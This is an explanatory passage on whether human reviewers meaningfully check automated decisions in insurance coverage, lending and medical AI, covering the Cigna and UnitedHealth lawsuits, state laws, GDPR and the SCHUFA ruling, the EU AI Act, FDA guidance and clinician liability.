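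## Insurance coverage and lending decisions

Several laws rely on doctors who review coverage decisions for insurers to protect patients from wrong automated denials. These doctors may have the clinical skill they need, but their working conditions can make it hard to use. They never meet the patient, may have only seconds for each case, and work for a company that saves money when they refuse coverage.

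### How a coverage decision runs

An insurer can decide before or after treatment whether to pay for it. Under prior authorization, the insurer must approve a treatment in advance as a condition of paying for it. This is common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). For cheaper tests, the insurer often decides afterwards, when the bill (the claim) arrives.

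Insurers differ in the details, but a decision usually goes through these steps:

1. The treating doctor's office sends a request or claim with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, sometimes with clinical notes.
2. Software compares the codes with the insurer's coverage policy and may approve a match immediately.
3. A nurse screens the remaining cases, and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides whether to refuse payment on medical grounds.
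4. The patient or the treating doctor can appeal to the insurer, and another reviewer looks at the case.
5. If the insurer refuses again, an outside reviewer may be able to overrule it.

The treating doctor exercises judgement at the first step and the insurer's medical director at the third. If only proposed denials reach the medical director, she can only change denials into approvals. Her mistakes can cost the insurer money, but they can't take away care that the software would have approved. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, provided they look at the denials.

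Nick van Terheyden's case shows how late a doctor's judgement can enter an insurance decision. His doctor ordered a $350 blood test for his bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. ProPublica reported in 2023 that his insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one usually requires the test. Seven months after the blood was taken, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

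### The insurer's doctor and the treating doctor

When a treating doctor decides what would help a patient, the insurer's doctor decides whether the plan has to pay for it, usually from documents alone. If the notes leave out that the patient lives alone and can't climb stairs, the treating doctor can ask, but the insurer's doctor may find no reason for a longer stay in a nursing facility.

An insurer's medical director also learns little from her mistakes. Unlike a treating doctor, who may see the patient again, she usually hears about a wrong denial only if someone appeals. Even then, a colleague may handle the appeal and never tell her the outcome.

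Her employer's financial interest is the hardest difference to design around. KFF reports that in 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. A private insurer that refuses such a stay saves a comparable sum. Insurers reply that some care is wasteful or harmful and that refusing it keeps premiums down. Both can be true, so a financial interest in denial isn't evidence that a particular denial was wrong. But it is a reason to check denials independently, because the insurer has less to gain from finding its mistaken denials than its mistaken payments.

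### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is Cigna's system for checking claims after the patient has had a test or treatment. The company lists the procedures it accepts for each illness, and software flags claims that don't match.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's medical directors signed flagged denials in batches without opening patients' files. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, the directors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

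At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 40 doctors full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list in 2014, Cigna estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, reading each patient's file would have cost more than the denial saved, so Cigna had little reason to hire people to do it.

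Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In a California lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, then approve the denial if they agree.

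The dispute over review time matters less than it seems because, by Cigna's own description, the doctor works mostly from information that the software has already compared. She could catch a software fault or a badly written rule, but however long she looked, she could not discover that van Terheyden had bone pain unless the claim mentioned it.

#### What the court has decided

The plaintiffs say that Cigna promised decisions by physicians, but that the physicians only rubber-stamped them. The court has let them proceed with claims that Cigna breached its duties to members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and broke California's unfair competition law. The court dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary of that ruling, the plaintiffs could not point to plan terms that guaranteed coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx.

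Letting a claim proceed means only that it is legally possible. The court has yet to decide how long the doctors spent or whether that was lawful. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of Cigna members. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

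### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx concerns bills for care that patients have already had, whereas the dispute over nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, is about whether patients can stay in care. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

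Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days based on an algorithm's output, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations.

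| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth's position | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool decide coverage? | Its predictions overrode the judgement of patients' doctors | The question rests on a "faulty premise", because the tool does not make coverage decisions | Left for later in the case |
| How often was it wrong? | It had a 90% error rate | Denies the allegation | Nothing yet |
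| Did the company break its contract? | Plan documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians" | Denies any liability | The claim may proceed |

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, and limited what remained to the terms of the plan documents. To succeed on the contract claim, the plaintiffs therefore have to show that nH Predict did work that the company had promised people would do, whether or not it was accurate.

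*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including those on whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. An assessor would ask for much the same documents, since the code alone can't show whether a reviewer felt free to disagree with a prediction.

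Pay and discipline could strongly influence whether staff depart from an AI tool's prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If that account is right, staff had formal authority to depart from the prediction but a strong reason not to do so.

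No court has certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

#### The 90% figure

The alleged 90% error rate is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. But under 1% of patients appeal, according to the plaintiffs in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, and those who do may have the strongest cases. The error rate among all denials could therefore be much lower than 90%.

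Government investigators have since published better figures on a related decision, whether to approve a patient's admission to a facility. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. naviHealth processed half of the requests and refused 14% of those it processed. When its refusals were appealed, 97% were reversed.

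These findings concern naviHealth as a contractor and don't show what nH Predict contributed. Other figures suggest that denial rates can be high without the tool. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 71% of those for long-term acute care hospitals. A naviHealth witness told the Minnesota court that the company does not use nH Predict for either. If that was also true in June 2024, people following other procedures refused a far higher share of those requests than naviHealth did for nursing facilities, where it used the tool.

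### Rules that name who must decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known attempt to have a qualified person make each denial. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

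The requirement of competence partly predates SB 1120. The plaintiffs in the PxDx case rely on an earlier section of California's health code, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to judge medical necessity. SB 1120 explicitly applies the principle to AI and limits the data that a tool may use. For instance, an insurer may not base a decision solely on a dataset about groups of patients, so a prediction drawn from six million other people would need support from the patient's own record.

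Other states' laws are worded differently in ways that matter to a designer. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits an insurer from making AI the *sole* basis for denying care on grounds of medical necessity, but a company could argue that a quick signature adds a second basis. Texas went further in 2025 by prohibiting automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly", though people can still disagree about whether software that flags a claim for refusal has partly made the decision. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

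In Medicare Advantage, a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The reviewer needs expertise in a field appropriate to the service, but need not share the treating doctor's specialty. In February 2024, Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay in care, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending that care.

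Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when it began testing the WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private technology companies use AI to screen requests for a limited set of services, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so the clinician who checks their software works for a company that gains from refusals, as at Cigna. Medicare says it adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews. Lower spending in those states would not show that the reviews work, because wrong refusals also save money.

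| Rule | Does the reviewer need relevant competence? | Does someone have to consider the individual patient? | Minimum time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Yes, in the specific clinical issues | Yes, including history and circumstances | None |
| Arizona | A medical director, with independent judgement | Yes | None |
| Nebraska's AI clause | Not specified | Only indirectly, because AI can't be the sole basis | None |
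| Medicare Advantage | Yes, in an appropriate field | Yes | None |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician | Yes, against Medicare's coverage criteria | None |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, but a duty to consider the patient's history implies one, because nobody can read a ten-page record in 1.2 seconds. A regulator could therefore enforce the duty without a new law by collecting screen logs. Without them, the only evidence of review the regulator sees is a licensed doctor's name on the letter.

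### When a credit score counts as the decision

The same problem arose earlier in lending, where software scores an applicant, an employee formally makes the decision, and the applicant can't tell whether the employee contributed anything to it. European law has gone further than the US insurance rules in addressing whether the employee or the software really made the decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The EU AI Act adds separate human oversight duties.

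Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A company therefore can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee click to approve each decision, a workaround that companies could also try with Nebraska's "sole basis" wording.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed another loophole in the rule. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a proper explanation, because the agency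 would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling makes what determined the outcome matter more than who signed the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. An assessor can similarly check how often applications with low scores are refused. If a bank's employees review 1,000 such applications and approve four, the bank nominally has a human in the loop, but the score determines 99.6% of the outcomes.

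That count, like any override rate, can mislead, so the assessor also has to look at what the employees did. If they asked for payslips in 300 cases and changed four decisions, they were probably reviewing the cases. If they opened no documents, the four approvals may have been favours.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind American courts, and the nH Predict case concerns a contract, but the ruling's reasoning fits the dispute well. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Under the SCHUFA approach, whether it does would depend on how strongly the people responsible for those decisions relied on its predictions.

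### When a loan officer's discretion helps

Researchers can also count how many borrowers repay their loans, whereas insurance decisions mostly lack a countable result. The repayment record is incomplete because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it is far better than the record for patients who never had the treatment.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a field experiment with lenders who received recommended credit limits from an AI model. Some lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the recommendations. On average, this discretion improved lending outcomes. Because the sliders were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a person can improve on a capable model's recommendations.

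The most likely reason is that lenders have information that the model lacks. A supplier may have heard that a customer has just lost its biggest buyer, months before any missed payment appears in the data. An insurer's medical director seldom has such information, but the treating doctor does. An insurer that wants the benefit of discretion should therefore make it easy for the two doctors to talk before it refuses coverage, instead of giving the medical director a slider.

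Discretion can also make lending worse. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often than those of human underwriters. This is compatible with the result of the other experiment, in which people adjusted a model's answer instead of doing the whole job themselves.

Human reviewers can also be biased. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu studied US mortgage officers with monthly lending targets and found that the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants narrowed towards the end of each month, when officers needed more loans. Applicants don't become more creditworthy at the end of the month, so part of the earlier gap probably came from the officers' discretion. Neither the overall approval rate nor a check that an officer had signed each file would have revealed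 this.

Pay affects how carefully people use their discretion. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked loan officers in India to judge real past applications under different pay schemes. Officers who earned more when their loans performed well screened applicants more carefully and made more profitable choices than those who earned more for each loan they approved. This was an experiment with past applications, so the effect may differ in a working bank. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. An insurer could apply the same idea by including in such a scorecard how many of each director's denials an independent doctor would have reversed.

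### A test for an assessor

An assessor judging whether an insurer's human review is real can start with four measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's specialty | Whether she is likely to understand the clinical issue | The right specialist may have no time, or may not see the patient's notes |
| Minutes per case | Whether she could have read the file | An average hides very short reviews, and an open file may go unread |
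| Share of recommendations changed | Whether disagreement ever happens | Good software and an inattentive reviewer can both produce a low share |
| Share of denials reversed on appeal | Whether a second look changes the outcome | Few patients appeal, and insurers reverse denials for several reasons |

The specialty check needs to be done for each case, because an insurer may employ a cardiologist and still have a paediatrician sign off heart scans. Even a matching specialty is weak evidence of skill, since the cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study described earlier differed widely in how many severe cases they recognised.

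The assessor should ask for the whole distribution of review times. If a doctor spends five seconds on each of 95 cases and 20 minutes on each of the other five, her average is just over a minute, even though she barely read 95 of the files.

The share of recommendations that reviewers change has the same faults as any other override rate. The assessor should read any targets, bonus schemes and disciplinary rules before interpreting it.

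Reversals on appeal attract the most attention and need the most care. KFF gives the Inspector General's figures for three kinds of facility, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed by the insurer | 21 | 72 | 84 |
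| Share of appeals reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Refused and never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |

Nursing facilities have by far the highest reversal rate, but long-term care hospitals have four times as many reversed refusals per 1,000 requests. An assessor who looked only at the reversal rate would wrongly investigate nursing facilities first. The last row is the most uncertain. Between about 17% and 99% of all refusals for nursing facilities were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were mistakes.

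Even the 17% figure depends on the assumption that a reversal means the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer might reverse a defensible refusal because the next stage is an independent review, and losing there would lower the plan's public star rating. The insurers' association AHIP told Becker's that the Inspector General had disregarded missing paperwork and other administrative reasons for denials. For example, an insurer may be right to refuse a request that lacks the therapist's notes, then right to approve it once the notes arrive. Even a justified refusal makes the patient wait, and an initial refusal delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average.

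A low reversal rate is not reassuring by itself either. The first reviewers may have been right, or the second reviewers may have deferred to them, as when Cigna's second doctor upheld the refusal of van Terheyden's test.

Independent doctors could fill the last row of the table by making their own decisions on a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, using the full medical record and without seeing the insurer's answer. If they would have approved 40 out of 200, the true share among all unappealed refusals is probably between about 14% and 26%. At 20 minutes per case, the sample would take 67 hours, about two-thirds of the time Cigna's doctors spent refusing 300,000 claims, according to ProPublica's figures, which Cigna disputes.

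## Legal duties and liability

The rules on insurance denials specify who must decide but set no minimum time for the decision. Similarly, laws on medical AI call for a clinician who can judge the system's output, but mostly leave the hospital to decide whether she has time to do so. If the patient is harmed, a court may still hold her responsible for what she approved or rejected.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

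The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. According to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, that includes devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, all the classes above the lowest.

The Act divides oversight between the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer, here a hospital). Article 14 tells the provider what to build. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

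- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, report that a breach of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

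Together, the two articles cover three of the four conditions for oversight described earlier: knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. Neither mentions the fourth, time. A regulator could argue that a doctor with 36 seconds for a three-minute check lacks "necessary support", but a hospital could reply that she has the right training and a working override button.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias also offers less protection than it seems to, since in the Pakistani trial planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI.

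#### Whether a person must check every output

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not clearly require a clinician to approve each output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out that "oversight" could mean verifying outputs or checking that the system works properly. In its example of prostate cancer software, reading every scan the software has cleared would defeat the software's purpose, so the paper suggests checking a random sample.

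Another part of Article 14 supports the looser reading. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until people have separately verified it. Lawmakers wrote no such rule for diagnoses, so a hospital may be able to comply with a human on the loop, although it would still need to show that this suits the risk.

The general duty to train staff is now less strict. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems. A radiologist's attendance record for a lecture might satisfy the general duty, but it is poor evidence of competence.

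### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
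| Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing. Software that helps a private insurer refuse to pay for a treatment does not obviously fit that description, so an insurer should take legal advice before assuming that the 2027 date applies.

The Act covers a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply regardless, which may matter to public hospitals. A private clinic that buys thyroid software in 2027 could use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The clinic can still ask in its contract for the human oversight features that Article 14 requires.

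Suppliers also lack detailed instructions. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, and it concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

#### The gap in device law

Until August 2028, the main EU law on medical AI products is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which does not specifically require human oversight. Its safety rules for software could imply that users need a way to override the software, but they do not define anyone's oversight duties or require hospitals to appoint a competent reviewer.

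The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The case for limiting Article 14 looks weak because the MDR has no equivalent. Article 26 is not among the provisions the Commission may limit under this power. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

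Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal, from December 2025, to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If lawmakers adopt it without adding an oversight duty to the MDR, hospitals could lose the clearest statement of what a reviewer needs.

### FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the clinician's ability to judge a recommendation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on that exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

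1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. Its maker intends her to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

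The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because it analyzes ultrasound images. It is therefore a device, even if the endocrinologist can easily check its output.

The blood thinner software discussed earlier reads the patient's record, so its status depends mainly on the third and fourth criteria. FDA (2026) gives a similar example, in which software takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a report and offers a prioritised list of treatments. Such software would meet the third criterion. For the fourth, FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how the maker developed and tested it. The output should also show when data are missing or unexpected, for example when the record has no recent kidney test.

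Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For instance, software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may avoid regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

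#### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, so developers had an incentive to list several options even when only one made sense. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. As Covington explains, FDA has kept its reading of the law and changed only what it enforces.

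The new allowance may not cover the blood thinner software, because both taking the drug and going without it can be reasonable for an 84-year-old who keeps falling. Software that simply tells her doctor to prescribe it would probably remain a device. But the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate, so the developer might argue that the allowance applies.

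According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), FDA now also accepts some risk scores and has moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. Cooley calls FDA's concern about this bias controversial, partly because the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support it. The experiments on prescribing and mammograms described earlier support the concern better than this weak citation does.

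#### If clinicians cannot review the basis

Software that does not enable independent review is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, but the legal test concerns the maker's intentions and design. FDA says that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but none of the four criteria sets a minimum review time. In one example of exempt software, FDA simply expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the advice.

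If a hospital gives a clinician only 36 seconds to review a recommendation from software that is exempt from FDA device regulation, the software probably remains exempt. FDA has not assessed the product and the clinician does not have time to assess its recommendation, so neither protects the patient. An assessor should therefore ask whether a product relies on this exemption and, if it does, watch clinicians use it at their normal speed.

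### Who is liable when something goes wrong

These rules do not determine who compensates an injured patient. In a malpractice case, the patient must generally show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the harm. A wrong AI output does not prove negligence, and someone involved may still be liable even if the output was correct.

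A *JAMA* analysis by W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues, which HealthExec summarises, identifies two choices that increase a US doctor's risk. She may reject an AI recommendation that follows established guidelines, or she may accept one that departs from them. The lower-risk entries in this table follow from the same rule:

| What the clinician did before the patient came to harm | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended something else |
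|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| Overrode the AI | Higher risk | Lower risk |

Suppose software correctly recommends an unusually high dose for one patient, but the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient gets worse. A court may still find that she did what most doctors would have done. If she had followed the software and it had been wrong, she would have had a harder time defending herself. The law therefore encourages her to use AI mainly to confirm standard treatment, even though the software could help most when standard treatment is wrong.

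How courts treat AI advice may change slowly. Price and colleagues expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice. If most specialists come to use a tool, ignoring it could fall below the standard of care.

#### Claims against the hospital and the maker

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by using software on patients the maker excluded. In the US, nurses tend to be employees, while doctors have often been independent contractors, although this has become less common. The hospital's liability may therefore depend partly on whether a nurse or a doctor reviewed the software's output.

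A patient can also bring a product liability claim against the maker, arguing that the software was defective or its warnings were inadequate. A human in the loop can make this claim harder to win. US courts often accept that a maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and the maker may argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A patient suing under it has to prove a defect, but not that the maker was careless.

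#### Why overriding can cost the clinician more

The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's example has a strong reason to accept the cancer flag even if she thinks it is wrong. As an invented illustration, suppose the tool flags 100 nodules that she considers harmless cysts, two of them are cancers, and each override takes five extra minutes to document.

| | She accepts every flag | She overrides every flag |
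|---|---|---|
| Patients who have an unnecessary biopsy | 98 | 0 |
| Cancers diagnosed late | 0 | 2 |
| Extra time on documentation | None | More than 8 hours |
| Patients with an obvious reason to sue her | Few, mainly those with complications | 2 |

Whether two earlier diagnoses justify 98 unnecessary biopsies depends on how fast the cancers would grow and what the patients want. But the endocrinologist's own incentives all favor the biopsy, because most of the harm from accepting a false alarm falls on patients, while she bears much of the burden of overriding one.

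She might still win in court. If guidelines would not recommend a biopsy for the cyst she saw, leaving it alone was standard care. But a lawsuit would take time and cause worry, and the patient's lawyer could show the jury that software had warned her. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates a plausible incentive but is not evidence of how often clinicians give in to it.

Designers can reduce the imbalance. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) recommends that designers of explainable AI systems consider physicians' legal needs, so that physicians can protect both patients and themselves. The thyroid tool could ask the physician for a brief reason both when she accepts a flag and when she rejects one, and save it with the image and the software version.

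Such a record is useful only if the hospital keeps it long enough. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer may be discovered years later. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could leave the endocrinologist unable to show what was on her screen.

### The argument that clinicians carry too much responsibility

Toro-Tobon argues that putting a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The clinician's presence allows faster deployment because she is supposed to catch whatever the developer missed. If she misses it too, she is the last person who could have prevented the harm.

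The burden is greatest where nobody else has checked the system. Toro-Tobon notes that emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores that regulators do not assess, and that family doctors often use unregulated general-purpose generative AI. Radiologists, by contrast, tend to work with regulated devices.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that regulators can test whether a product works in general and hospitals can test whether it works on their own patients, but much of the remaining work falls to the clinician treating the patient. Price contends that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for this work, and that giving the physician final responsibility no longer reflects how medicine is practiced.

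One of his examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. As with the sepsis model described earlier, an individual clinician would be unlikely to discover this. She also could not rely on the supplier's documents to determine whether a tool suited her patients. The Regulatory Review reports Price's finding that the racial makeup of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

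Small hospitals are least able to test AI tools themselves, so they depend more on individual clinicians, who may also be scarce. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price describes a tool that could do an ophthalmologist's work in a place without one. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool no longer helps the patients who need it most.

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *JAMA Health Forum*. Myers says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* reports the team's warning that the extra legal risk and strain could increase burnout and medical errors.

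The evidence that clinicians miss AI errors is much stronger than the evidence about how courts will treat them. Doctors were liable for negligent diagnoses before AI, but a doctor may now have to defend her response to an error that somebody else's product introduced, without being able to inspect the product. Courts could take that into account when they decide what a competent colleague would have noticed.

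### Why patients may want a named professional

Removing the clinician's responsibility could leave patients with nobody to question. Suppose a patient learns that her cancer diagnosis came a year late. The hospital refers her to the software supplier, and the supplier replies that the hospital used the software incorrectly. If a named doctor made the decision, at least one person has to explain it, and a licensing body can investigate whether the doctor acted properly.

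Even Medical Protection, which helps clinicians facing legal claims, has a framework in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off AI outputs. AMIA also wants accountable humans in the loop, but says it is not enough for a clinician to check the output and wants the organisation to be accountable too.

A doctor can explain why she accepted a model's result, but usually not why the model was wrong. The patient needs information from the supplier to learn that. Mansi and Riedl (2025) point out in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare* that people often look to AI explanations to prevent harm, but laws and policies also shape how harmed patients can obtain redress. An explanation written only to help a doctor decide may not help her patient find out who was at fault.

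The argument for having a named professional best supports requiring that person to explain the decision, tell the patient about an error and help put it right. It does not show that she should pay damages for a defect she could not have detected.

### Ways to share liability

Several proposals would divide responsibility differently. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible diagnostic entity, because both make mistakes and software design already shapes medical decisions. Price would limit the clinician to clearly defined tasks in the short term. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems for use with minimal clinical oversight and experts to audit random samples of their results.

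| Proposal | Where responsibility would fall | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Mostly on organisations that design and deploy AI | A clinician might check less carefully if she faces no consequences |
| Aiersilan | On the physician and AI as one entity | Software cannot pay damages, so someone still has to divide the bill |
| Price | More on regulators, hospitals and medical organisations; less on the individual clinician | Few systems may work safely without an expert in every setting |
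| No-fault compensation | On a fund that pays harmed patients without deciding who was negligent | The fund may give hospitals and makers little reason to prevent errors |

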